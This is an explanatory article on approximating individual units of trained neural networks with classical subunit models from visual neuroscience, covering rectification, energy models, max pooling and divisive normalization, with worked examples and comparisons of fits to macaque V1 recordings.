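# Approximating trained neural network units with simple subunit models

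## What it means to replace a network unit with a simpler model

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it and passes one number on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the network as a whole does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Nobody designs the individual units, so a researcher can read every weight in the trained network and still have little idea what a given unit responds to.

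One way to find out what a trained unit computes is to replace it in the analysis with a simpler model, with a few parts, that gives nearly the same response to the same inputs. The approach comes from visual neuroscience, where researchers have long described cells in the eye and brain as combinations of a few simple detectors.

### What a unit computes

In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a unit receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer, and its weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives about 0.67. This weighted sum is the unit's pre-activation (most networks also add a constant, the bias). The unit then applies a nonlinearity, in this case rectification, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is also about 0.67. A neighbouring unit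 with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a pre-activation of about −3.02, so its output is zero. A pre-activation of −0.01 would also have given zero, so you can't tell from the output alone whether a unit was strongly suppressed or barely affected.

Authors define "unit" differently. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any function that turns the network's inputs into a single number, including a weighted mixture of several neurons. In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses the same weights to compute a sum at every position. The resulting map of numbers is called a channel. Some authors call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for one position in it. A small model needs a single number to predict, so the convenient choice of unit is one neuron, or one channel at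 one position.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect its response. For a unit in the first layer, this is a patch the size of the filter. Receptive fields grow with depth because later units take input from several earlier units, each with its own patch. Neuroscientists also use the term for the pattern of which spots of light within the patch raise the response and which lower it. A feature is a property of the input that a response tracks, such as an edge at some angle, a colour, or a dog's snout.

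If units only computed weighted sums, depth would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Rectification prevents this. Each rectified unit is on for some images and off for others, so a unit in the third layer follows a different weighted sum of the pixels depending on which earlier units are on. The number of possible combinations grows very fast with each layer. This gives networks their power. Even with a single layer of units between input and output, a network with enough of them can approximate any continuous function, as the primer *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) explains. It also makes the function of a deep unit unreadable when written out in full. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) counted 12,864 kernels (slices of a filter that each read one channel) leading into one filter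 in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that is small by later standards.

### Small models made of subunits

The simplest candidate replacement is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model, which applies one linear filter to the input and then one nonlinearity to the result. A first-layer unit is already an LN model, but for deeper units the LN model tends to be too simple. Recordings from real neurons give a sense of how much it can miss. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice to natural images. LN models accounted for 0.31 of the explainable variance, which is the variance that repeats when the same image is shown again, while small models with two convolutional layers accounted for 0.71. More data does not close this kind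 of gap. For example, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describe a cell that tolerates some shift in the position of a bar. A linear model will mispredict this cell's responses no matter how much data it is fitted to.

A toy case shows how a single LN model can fail. Suppose a unit should respond to a dark-to-light edge (dark on the left, light on the right) at either of two positions. Each position scores +1 if that edge is there, −1 if the reverse edge is there, and 0 if there is no edge. An LN model has to add the two scores before it rectifies. If the left position has a dark-to-light edge and the right position has the reverse, the scores cancel and the model gives zero, although the edge it should detect is present. Rectifying each score before adding them fixes this. Each rectified edge detector is then a subunit, an LN element whose output combines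 with the outputs of others to give the response.

Adding is only one way to combine them. Feature integration is the general name for the rule by which a unit combines simpler features, and the same two edge detectors can serve several rules:

| Input | One filter (LN model) | Add the subunits | Take the larger | Require both | Right suppresses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge at left only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
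| Edge at right only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge at both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge at left, reverse edge at right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Require both" adds the subunit outputs, subtracts 1 and rectifies again. Adding the outputs and taking the larger one both produce a unit that responds to either edge, and they give different results only for the input with two edges.

Such models use a short list of canonical nonlinearities: rectification, squaring, max pooling (taking the largest of several values), multiplication, and divisive normalization, which divides a response by a constant plus the pooled activity of other elements. The term "canonical" comes from the neuroscientists Carandini and Heeger, who applied it to divisive normalization because, as *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) recounts, the same operation appears with little variation across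 many brain systems and species, from the fly's sense of smell to the coding of reward in parietal cortex. Limiting models to a short list of operations sacrifices some accuracy but makes them easier to understand. Because the operations overlap (Heeger has noted that normalization can approximate max pooling), a good fit with one does not prove that the unit uses it.

A reduced model is a much smaller model that approximates one unit's response over a stated set of inputs. When Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) reduced a network model of the retina in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, they looked for the minimal subnetwork behind its response to one given kind of stimulus, such as a train of flashes or a moving bar. The choice of inputs matters because a reduction that holds for flashes may fail on films of natural scenes. *SymTorch* (2026) describes software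 for a related approach, which searches for a closed-form formula to replace a component of a network instead of choosing from a fixed set of models.

### What a rule adds to a list of exciting inputs

The usual way to study a unit takes much less work. Researchers find the images in a large set that excite the unit most, or they start from noise and repeatedly adjust an image to maximize the unit's response. These methods need no theory of the unit and often provide a good first guess. *DUNE* (2026), a recent method for separating the meanings of units that have several, still begins by collecting top-activating examples.

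However, the inputs that excite a unit most do not determine the rule it follows. In the table above, an edge at both positions is the most exciting input for the single filter, the adding unit and the unit that requires both edges. The images that excite them most would therefore look the same, even though the three units behave quite differently on all other inputs.

Most of a unit's effect on the network comes from inputs that don't activate it most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. On average, the 15 images that most excited a channel accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, the top 100 for about 1.5%, and the top tenth for less than a third. Looking at the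 strongest images first is still reasonable, because they matter more than average ones (15 out of 50,000 is only 0.03%). But a reduced model also has to predict the weaker responses, which can come from different things. One channel near the end of the network, for example, responded most to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to dog-like animals.

The images that most excite a unit tend to lack whatever inhibits it, so they don't reveal the inhibitor. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a small network wired by hand after a classic model of motion vision in the fly. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, which makes it in effect two subunits with opposite signs. The most exciting inputs revealed the preference for rightward motion, but not that leftward motion counts against it. Searching for inputs that minimise the pre-activation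 did reveal this. The search has to use the pre-activation because rectification sets all negative values to zero. The same approach seems useful for brain cells. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, the images that least activate neurons in monkey visual cortex form coherent groups, much as the most activating ones do. Looking at both ends of the range helps, but we still have to guess how the unit behaves in the middle and how its subunits combine.

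A reduced model takes extra work to build, but it predicts a number for every input, including inputs not used to build it. If it predicts 0 for a single edge and the unit responds with 1, the model is wrong, regardless of how anyone interprets what the pictures have in common. A common score is the explained variance, or R², the share of the variation in the unit's response that the model predicts. Verbal labels can also be tested, and they have not done well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked machine-written descriptions of neurons in a language model and found that they were poor guides to which inputs activate a neuron, with little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described. The paper concludes by favouring structured formalisms, such as programs, over prose explanations.

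Hamblin and colleagues cut the 12,864 kernels upstream of an AlexNet filter down to 13, and the filter's responses across 2,000 images still correlated highly with the original ones. The reduction revealed that the heaviest connections effectively detect a magenta dot at the middle right of the receptive field, whereas the synthetic image that most excites the filter had suggested something far more elaborate. This was a favourable case, and other filters in the same network lost their responses quickly as kernels were removed.

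### Units that mix unrelated features

A unit may follow more than one rule. Many units are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. Hamblin and colleagues examined another AlexNet filter that responds to both the faces of terriers and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. To check whether these images share a visual feature that people overlook, they pruned the network twice, once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to metal. The two remaining subnetworks used mostly the same first-layer filters but diverged after that, and each kept its own response while losing the other. When they split the images at random instead, the subnetworks did not diverge. At least for this filter, a single output combines two different computations.

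The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units, so features share units and interfere with one another. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted mixture of units, and the directions are not at right angles. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) found support for this in an early layer of a ResNet-50. For directions obtained by clustering the layer's activity, the top images resembled each other more than they did for single units. Superposition predicts this result, but the result does not prove it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses.

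Someone building a reduced model has to choose between modeling the unit itself and modeling a direction in activation space. A model of the unit may need several unrelated branches, so it can be accurate without making the unit easier to understand. Modeling a direction may be simpler, but it assumes that the direction was well chosen, which could be wrong. The problem is hard to avoid in language models, where published estimates of the share of units with a single meaning range from 0% to 35%, according to Mineault and colleagues.

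### Where the practice stands

The fullest reductions so far are of networks trained to predict the responses of biological neurons. Such a network, often called a digital twin, takes an image and predicts the response of each recorded cell. Experimenters can show it far more images than they could show an animal. Tanaka and colleagues reduced a twin of the salamander retina to a few pathways per stimulus. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) went furthest, in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*. They compressed a 60-million-parameter model of the monkey visual area V4 into models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy, then traced how one of these smaller models detects dots.

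This setting is probably favourable because each output of a twin stands for one cell, so it is clear which unit to explain, and because neuroscience already had a family of small models to aim for. The drawback is that explaining the twin does not by itself explain the cell. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a comparison of twins of mouse V1, found that a model's accuracy in predicting neurons does not fully characterise what goes on inside it.

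There is less work on units from networks trained for tasks such as image classification. Hamblin and colleagues pruned filters in several classifiers. Earlier, another group identified a family of curve detectors in a large classifier, measured their responses to curves of varying angle and bend, and built a replacement circuit with hand-set weights that reproduced the main findings. Research from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have changed this much. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) analyses ResNet-50 and models of the retina, but for ResNet-50 it examines which groups of channels act together to drive the output, not how a single channel computes its response. Much of the field has meanwhile moved from single units to features spread across many units. The survey by Barez and colleagues has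 a long chapter on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, and another on circuits, but none on fitting subunit models to individual units.

The two kinds of network can overlap. The V4 twins in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) consist of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 with a linear readout fitted to each neuron. Reducing such a twin to a small model therefore also means reducing part of a network that was never trained on brain recordings.

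## The classical subunit models and their standard nonlinearities

Most of the small models that researchers can use to approximate a network unit come from recordings in the retina and the visual cortex. Neuroscientists added each model to reproduce a cell response that earlier models could not, so the history also explains what each part is for.

In these models, x is the input, such as the pixel values of an image patch, and a filter k is a list of weights of the same length. A subunit's drive, s = k · x, is the weighted sum of the input. We write rect(s) for rectification and r for the response. We use the same example for every model, with two subunits whose drives are 3 and −1. The input matches the first filter well and faintly resembles the photographic negative of the second.

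### From one filter to a pool of subunits

The LN model has a single filter and a single nonlinearity f:

r = f(k · x)

The LN model suits the simple cells of V1. A simple cell might respond to a bright bar with dark flanks at one place and one angle, but not when bright and dark are swapped. In the biological interpretation, the weights stand for the strengths of the cell's synapses, and f stands for the conversion of membrane voltage into a firing rate. In the example, the LN model adds the two drives before applying f and gets 3 + (−1) = 2. If bright and dark are swapped, the drives become −3 and 1, the sum is −2, and the rectified response is 0. Adding the outputs of two filters is equivalent to using one filter, k₁ + k₂, so the model has no subunits in any useful sense.

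In the early 1960s Hubel and Wiesel found that many other V1 cells in the cat, which they called complex cells, had receptive fields with no separate bright-preferring and dark-preferring regions. A complex cell responds to both bright and dark bars of the right orientation, at any of several positions. No single filter can do this, whatever nonlinearity follows it. In 1962 they proposed that a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at different positions. *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1* (Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli, 2015) traces subunit models back to this proposal, which Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst made quantitative in 1978.

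Hochstein and Shapley reached a similar conclusion about the retina in 1976, when they studied Y cells in cats. Y cells are ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. They respond to stripes much finer than their receptive fields, although a single filter that wide would average the stripes away. Suppose fine stripes give two subunits drives of 2 and −2. When the bright and dark stripes swap, the drives become −2 and 2. The plain sum is 0 both times. If each subunit rectifies before the cell adds, the sum is 2 both times, so the cell responds at every swap. Hochstein and Shapley therefore modelled the Y cell as a sum of small nonlinear subunits, and Victor and Shapley developed the model further in 1979.

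Both proposals are LN-LN models, with the general form

r = g(w₁ f(k₁ · x) + w₂ f(k₂ · x) + …)

where f is the subunit nonlinearity, the weights w set how much each subunit counts, and g is the output nonlinearity. With f as rectification and equal weights, the running example gives 3 + 0 = 3, where the single filter gave 2. Vintch, Zaharia and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient and direct estimation of a neural subunit model for sensory coding*, list further cells that seem to need such a form, among them ganglion cells in guinea pigs and monkeys and some neurons in V2, the next visual area after V1, that respond to angles or to edges in depth.

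### Squaring, taking the largest and multiplying

Adelson and Bergen published the energy model in 1985 as an account of how people perceive motion, and it became the standard description of complex cells. It reduces Hubel and Wiesel's pool to two filters and squares their outputs:

r = (k₁ · x)² + (k₂ · x)²

The two filters form a quadrature pair. They have the same orientation and stripe width, but one is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. When a matching grating of strength A appears at phase φ, the drives are A cos φ and A sin φ. Since cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the response is A² wherever the stripes fall. In the example, the drives are 3 and −1, so the response is 9 + 1 = 10. Sliding the grating by a quarter of a cycle changes the drives to 1 and 3. The response is still 10, whereas the plain sum would have gone from 2 to 4.

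Squaring can also be described in terms of rectified cells, because s² = rect(s)² + rect(−s)². Each squared filter represents two simple cells with opposite preferences, so the pair represents four. A fuller version of the model subtracts the squared outputs of a second pair to represent suppression. The same sum of squares appears in models of the auditory nerve, where it gives the envelope of a sound, meaning its slowly changing loudness. The model probably has too few filters for V1, since experiments had indicated by 2012 that complex cells, and most simple cells, need more than two shifted filters.

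Max pooling keeps only the largest drive:

r = max(s₁, s₂, …)

Max pooling gives 3 for the example, the same as the rectified sum. The two rules differ when several subunits are weakly active. With three drives of 1, the rectified sum is still 3, but max pooling gives 1. Riesenhuber and Poggio used max pooling in their 1999 model, *Hierarchical models of object recognition in cortex*, partly for this reason. Neurons in the higher visual areas can keep responding to a preferred object when it moves or when other objects surround it, and a sum would mix in the weak activity that the other objects cause. Eickenberg and colleagues later fitted a related rule to V1, a logical OR in which a match to any of several shifted filters is enough to produce a response. They found that it suited complex cells best.

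Max pooling is also easy to build from rectification. For any two numbers, max(a, b) = a + rect(b − a), so a network with only rectified units can compute their maximum exactly with one extra layer.

Multiplication, r = s₁ × s₂, is the natural formula for a response that requires two things at once. In the 1950s Hassenstein and Reichardt used it to explain how insects detect motion. In their model, the signal from one point in the image is delayed and then multiplied by the signal from its neighbour, so the product is large only when something has moved from the first point to the second. The running example gives −3, or 0 if both drives are rectified first. Multiplication can also be written in terms of squares, since s₁ × s₂ equals a quarter of (s₁ + s₂)² − (s₁ − s₂)², which in the running example is (4 − 16)/4 = −3. A model with one excitatory and one suppressive squared subunit can therefore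 compute the product without multiplying s₁ by s₂ directly.

### Dividing by the activity of others

None of the formulas so far describes the effect of contrast well. As the contrast of a grating rises, the response of a V1 cell climbs and then levels off. It levels off at about the same contrast even when the cell responds weakly to the grating's orientation and is firing far below its maximum rate. A ceiling on the firing rate therefore can't explain the leveling off, which must depend on the contrast of the image rather than the cell's own activity.

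There is a related puzzle in cross-orientation inhibition. A grating at right angles to the preferred one may have no effect on a cell when it appears alone, but reduce the response when an experimenter lays it over the preferred grating. Divisive normalization, which neuroscientists proposed for V1 in the early 1990s, accounts for both observations. In the notation used here, subunit j responds with

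rⱼ = sⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + p₁s₁ⁿ + p₂s₂ⁿ + …)

The subunits in the denominator form the normalization pool, and the weights p set how much each contributes. The constant σ prevents division by zero and sets the contrast at which the response starts to level off. The exponent n is often about 2. With n = 2, σ = 1 and equal pool weights of 1, the first subunit in the example has a response of 9/(1 + 9 + 1) = 9/11, or about 0.82, and the second has a response of 1/11. Raising the contrast tenfold changes the drives to 30 and −10. The energy model's response then grows from 10 to 1,000, while the first subunit's normalized response rises only from 0.82 to 0.90.

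Normalization can also make the same stimulus excite a cell in one setting and suppress it in another. Suppose n = 1 and σ = 1, and a preferred grating drives the cell by its full contrast and a second grating by a fifth of its contrast, while both add their full contrast to the pool. At a contrast of 4, the preferred grating alone gives 4/5 = 0.8, and the second alone gives 0.8/5 = 0.16. Together they give 4.8/9, or about 0.53, so the second grating excites the cell when shown alone but reduces its response to the preferred grating. An LN model with a rising output nonlinearity cannot do this, because each weight has a fixed sign.

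In 2008 Kouh and Poggio published *A canonical neural circuit for cortical nonlinear operations*, which derives several of these rules from a single formula. The inputs xᵢ are firing rates, so they are never negative, and the response is

y = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + …) / (c + (x₁^q + x₂^q + …)^m)

In the circuit behind the formula, excitatory inputs provide the numerator and a pool of inhibitory cells provides the denominator. Setting m to 0 makes the denominator constant, which leaves a weighted sum when p = 1 and the energy model, up to scale, when p = 2. With p = q = 2 and m = 1, the formula is divisive normalization. With p = q + 1, m = 1 and a negligible c, it approximates the maximum. Inputs of 3 and 1, the sizes of the two drives in the example, give (27 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 2.8 for q = 2 and about 2.93 for q = 3. With p = 1, q = 2 and m = ½, the unit responds most strongly to a particular pattern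 across its inputs, whatever their overall strength. If its weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, inputs of 3 and 1 and inputs of 6 and 2 both give the highest possible response, and inputs of 1 and 3 give 60% of it.

Because the exponents can vary continuously, a real unit may fall between two named rules, so whether to call it a max unit or a normalizing unit is partly a matter of degree.

| Rule | Formula for two drives | Developed for | Drives 3 and −1 | Drives −3 and 1 |
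|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter (LN) | rect(s₁ + s₂) | Simple cells | 2 | 0 |
| Rectified subunits | rect(s₁) + rect(s₂) | Complex cells, Y cells | 3 | 1 |
| Energy model | s₁² + s₂² | Motion perception, then complex cells | 10 | 10 |
| Max pooling | max(s₁, s₂) | Object recognition | 3 | 1 |
| Multiplication | s₁ × s₂ | Motion detection in insects | −3 | −3 |
| Normalization (first subunit) | s₁² / (1 + s₁² + s₂²) | Contrast effects in V1 | 9/11 | 9/11 |

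### The convolutional subunit model

For a long time, these models were easier to write down than to fit to a particular cell. An LN-LN model with many free filters has too many parameters for the data from a recording session. Vintch and his co-authors reduced the number by assuming that all of a cell's subunits are copies of one another at different positions. This is the same weight sharing as in a convolutional network, and it follows Hubel and Wiesel's description of the complex cell quite literally.

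The model has two channels, one excitatory and one suppressive. At each position p in the receptive field, the excitatory channel applies its filter k to the patch of the stimulus there, xₚ, and passes the result through a nonlinearity f. It then adds up the results with a weight wₚ for each position. The suppressive channel does the same with its own filter q, nonlinearity h and weights vₚ. A final rectifying nonlinearity g converts the difference into a firing rate, with b as a baseline:

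E = sum over p of wₚ f(k · xₚ)

S = sum over p of vₚ h(q · xₚ)

r = g(E − S + b)

The filters extend over time as well as space, so they can respond more strongly to one direction of motion. The shapes of f and h are also fitted to the data. Each is a piecewise linear curve with 13 adjustable heights, so a subunit can rectify, square or do something in between. Fitting alternates between the filters and the remaining parameters.

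This one model can describe both classic cell types with different settings. For an example simple cell, the fit relied mainly on one channel, the nonlinearity passed only positive drives, and the weights were concentrated in a small region. For an example complex cell, the nonlinearity was roughly a square, equally sensitive to both signs, and the weights covered a much broader region. More complex cells had larger pooling regions relative to their filters. Separating the filter from the pooling region is useful because the filter describes what the cell detects, while the weights describe where it detects it and with how much tolerance for position.

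Vintch and colleagues tested the model on macaque V1 neurons in two experiments. The first used 52 neurons that had responded to flickering black and white bars. In the second, they recorded 38 neurons responding to a flickering grid of 16 by 16 pixels. They compared the model with an LN model, an energy model and a model based on spike-triggered covariance, which derives a set of filters from how the stimuli that precede spikes vary. They scored each model by the average correlation between predicted firing rate and actual spike count on data not used for fitting.

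| Model | Flickering bars | Flickering pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LN | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Spike-triggered covariance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Convolutional subunits | 0.29 | 0.27 |

These correlations look low mostly because a neuron's spike count varies between presentations of the same stimulus. For 21 of the cells, the experimenters showed one sequence 20 times and used the average response to 19 repeats to predict the response to the remaining one. A model that uses only the stimulus can't be expected to predict much better than this average. The subunit model did 76% as well as the average, and the covariance model did 49% as well.

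The LN and energy models performed worse than the subunit model because they were too rigid. The LN model could describe only simple cells and the energy model only complex ones. The covariance model was too flexible. It fitted the training data better than the subunit model did, but its score on new data was only 67% of its training score, compared with 96% for the subunit model. Its filters must also be orthogonal, so they spread out into shapes that real cells don't generally show. Vintch and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance model could perform as well as the subunit model with enough data, but in their earlier simulations it needed more than ten times as much to do so.

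In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the flexible curves f and h with the best-fitting quadratic functions, and accuracy hardly changed. The shared filters and the pooling accounted for most of the accuracy. A good fit of this kind therefore supports the claim that a cell pools shifted copies of a filter, but it provides little evidence about the exact shape of the subunit nonlinearity.

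The model also leaves out normalization. Vintch and colleagues argued that it was unnecessary because constant noise keeps a neuron's sensitivity steady. When they used the fitted models to predict responses to drifting gratings, which have a higher effective contrast, they had to refit the output nonlinearity. The subunit model then predicted direction preferences better than the other models, but all four predicted tuning that was too broad.

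### Where the models fall short on natural images

Natural images are a harder test because contrast and structure vary from one image to the next. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) showed two awake monkeys 1,450 natural images, along with textures synthesized from them, for 60 milliseconds each. They fitted several models to 166 V1 neurons and scored each model by the share of explainable variance it predicted.

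Their shallow models included an LN model, a network with one convolutional layer that closely resembles the convolutional subunit model, and a hand-built bank of Gabor filters (striped patches that fade at the edges) with energy-model terms. They compared these with two deep models. One was a three-layer convolutional network trained on the recordings. For the other, they took one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, and fitted only a weighted readout from that layer to each neuron.

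Two years later Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, went back to the same recordings. They retrained the subunit model and the three-layer network, and added models with a normalization stage. The two sets of results are easiest to read together:

| Model | Cadena and colleagues | Burg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LN | 16.3% | |
| One layer of learned subunits | 34.5% | 46.6% |
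| Gabor filters with energy terms | 45.6% | |
| Subunits with uniform normalization | | 48.9% |
| Subunits with learned normalization | | 49.6% |
| Three-layer network | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| Readout from VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% | |

Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 is several nonlinear steps away from the image, and that the best models needed at least four. The strongest support for this is that VGG-19's first layer predicted only 31% of the explainable variance, and the score rose up to the fifth layer before falling. But the receptive fields of VGG-19's units also grow with depth, so a deeper layer may fit better just because its receptive fields are the right size. To check this, the researchers showed the network the images at other scales. The best layer changed with scale, but the fifth layer at the original scale still scored slightly higher than any other combination of layer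 and scale.

The table suggests a smaller gap than the 2019 comparison of learned models did. The Gabor bank is an LN-LN model, and it was within about six points of VGG-19. After Burg and colleagues retrained the learned subunit model, it also came within six points of the best deep network. Much of the original 15-point difference between one learned layer and three seems to have come from how the shallow model was set up and trained. These later subunit models are also richer than the one with two filters per cell, because they learn 32 filters for the whole population and each neuron can use any of them.

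Cadena and colleagues had found that the deep models outperformed simpler ones by about the same margin for simple and complex cells, and for sharply and broadly tuned ones. This suggested that the remaining gap came from some general operation that most cells share, and they named normalization as one candidate. Burg and colleagues closed about half the gap by inserting a normalization stage between the subunits and the readout. They kept the readout weights non-negative, so any suppression had to come from the division.

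Normalization added only three points to the model's score on natural images, but it changed the model's behaviour considerably. The researchers showed each fitted model its preferred grating patch and then overlaid a second patch at right angles. In the model with learned normalization, about half the cells lost at least 10% of their response, while the plain subunit model showed almost no such inhibition. Two reduced models can therefore score nearly the same on natural images but differ in whether one feature suppresses another.

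In the fitted model, subunits with similar orientations contributed about 1.5 times as much to the normalization pool as dissimilar ones, contrary to the usual assumption that nearby cells of every orientation contribute equally. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for normalization in general, since a model with a uniform pool scored only 0.7 points lower. Burg and colleagues argue that random imperfections in the data would not produce weights that fall off so regularly with the difference in orientation. Their small images mostly covered the receptive field itself, so the results don't show whether the area around it contributes to suppression.

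Other researchers have questioned whether V1 needs so many steps. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, analyzed the components of their networks and attributed most of the advantage over older models to thresholding and convolution, which are both already present in a subunit model. *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization* (2021) uses a single convolutional layer with rectification and max pooling for a set of recordings made with pattern stimuli, because earlier tests had found no benefit from more layers. Miao and Tong (2023), in *Convolutional neural network models of neuronal responses in macaque V1*, also argue that the nonlinear processing in V1 is limited.

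Measurement may also explain part of the apparent failure on complex cells. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, fitted a small convolutional model with an adjustable rectifier to cells in the cat. Complex cells responded less reliably than simple ones, and correcting for this brought the model's accuracy on complex cells closer to its accuracy on simple cells.

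The disagreement over depth probably stems from the stimuli and the training as much as from the cells. No model in the table predicts much more than half of the explainable variance on natural images, so the deep networks are also incomplete. For most purposes, a layer of rectified or squared subunits with excitation and suppression is a sensible starting point. Normalization is the first thing to add if responses level off with contrast, or if a feature that evokes no response alone reduces the response to another feature.

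### What "canonical" claims

In neuroscience, the word "canonical" carries a factual claim, though it can also make a short list of operations look like a discovery about how all such systems work. *Computational model links normalization to chemoarchitecture in the human visual system* (Aqil, Knapen and Dumoulin, 2024) defines canonical computations as mathematical operations that the brain uses in many contexts, with parameters that vary between contexts. Fukushima made a claim of this kind in 1980, when he suggested that every visual area of the cortex repeats the pooling of rectified filter outputs. Vintch and his co-authors called the LN-LN form "canonical but constrained", and reported that their 2012 version explained a significant amount of the variance in V2 and the motion area MT as well as V1.

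The evidence is broadest for normalization, which researchers have also used to describe hearing, touch, attention and working memory, as *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) sets out. The biological mechanism behind the formula varies, though. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* (2025) lists mechanisms including inhibition within the cortex, synapses that weaken with use, inhibition of the incoming fibres, and feedback loops that amplify weak inputs more than strong ones. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024) analyse one such loop in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*. They show that with a simple choice of recurrent connections, the activity settles at exactly the value the normalization formula gives, while other connections give that value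 only approximately.

Normalization varies even within V1. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* (2020) describes clear differences between cortical layers in how wide an area normalization covers, which orientations it favours and how quickly it acts. A formula with an adjustable exponent, constant and pool can fit these differences. This makes the formula useful, but it also weakens the claim that the brain repeats one operation, because a flexible enough formula would fit many parts of the brain even if their operations differed.

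Modeling units in artificial networks requires less guesswork because the operations are listed in the code. VGG-19 uses rectification and max pooling but has no operation that squares or divides, so if a normalization model fits one of its units well, the unit must be approximating division with several rectified steps. Some other networks do divide, using batch normalization or layer normalization, two standard aids to training that Rawat and colleagues treat as special cases of divisive normalization. Layer normalization always divides by a measure of the network's current activity. After training, batch normalization normally uses stored averages instead, so it only rescales each unit by a fixed amount and cannot produce suppression that depends on the input.

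The canonical operations are useful for describing network units mainly because people understand them well and can compare units by them. If the same few operations kept fitting units across different architectures, including those with no such operation built in, that would also be evidence about the networks themselves.

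## Choosing the unit, its inputs and the conditions to cover

Before fitting any of these models to a network unit, a researcher has to decide which number the model should predict, what it should take as input, and what range of conditions it should cover. These decisions can matter as much as the choice between squaring and rectification. For example, one AlexNet channel appears to detect sharp points when tested with simple shapes, but slanted lines when tested with photographs.

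### A unit, a channel or a direction

Suppose the units in a layer respond to an image with a₁, a₂ and so on. A direction in activation space gives each unit a weight v, and its response is

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the same fitting methods work for both. But a direction that mixes many units usually involves more computation to simplify. If the layer rectifies its outputs, a direction that mixes 500 units is a sum of 500 rectified terms, each with its own computation.

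Modelling a channel at one position loses little, because the units at the other positions are shifted copies. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, counted over 1.5 million units in AlexNet but only 22,096 distinct ones, even though they counted the rectified, pooled and normalized versions of each channel separately. They studied only the unit at the centre of each channel. Modelling the whole channel requires reducing its responses at all positions to one number, such as their mean or maximum, which adds a pooling stage that the network may not have.

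The choice between units and directions is more contentious. Smolensky argued in 1986 that the concepts a network uses need not correspond to individual units. Polysemantic units, such as the AlexNet filter that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, suggest that they often don't correspond. Researchers who study language models have therefore largely turned to sparse autoencoders, whose features are directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

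Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on units too early. They traced which units in a language model's feed-forward layers affect its behaviour, and found that units described that behaviour as sparsely as autoencoder features did. About 100 units were enough to control whether the model's verbs agreed with their subjects. For scale, Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has 239,616 such units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a larger model, where short descriptions of units predicted their strong activations.

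These results show that one behaviour may need few units, but those units may still be polysemantic, meaning that each serves several behaviours. A unit in the agreement circuit could also respond to something unrelated in other texts. The results therefore weaken the case for abandoning units, but they don't show that each unit computes something simple.

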